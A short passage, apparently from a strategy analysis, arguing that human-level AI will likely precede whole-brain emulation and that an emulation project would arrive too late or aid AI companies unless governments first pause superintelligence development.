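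The analysis predicts that human-level AI will arrive before emulation, probably within ten years. It estimates that scanning and testing a human brain could easily take more than a year, even with help from superintelligent AI. Emulated researchers would then arrive too late unless governments had already stopped companies from building superintelligence through ordinary AI development. Such a pause would also keep companies from using discoveries about the brain to build more powerful AI. Without a pause, a large emulation project would probably help the companies it was meant to overtake.
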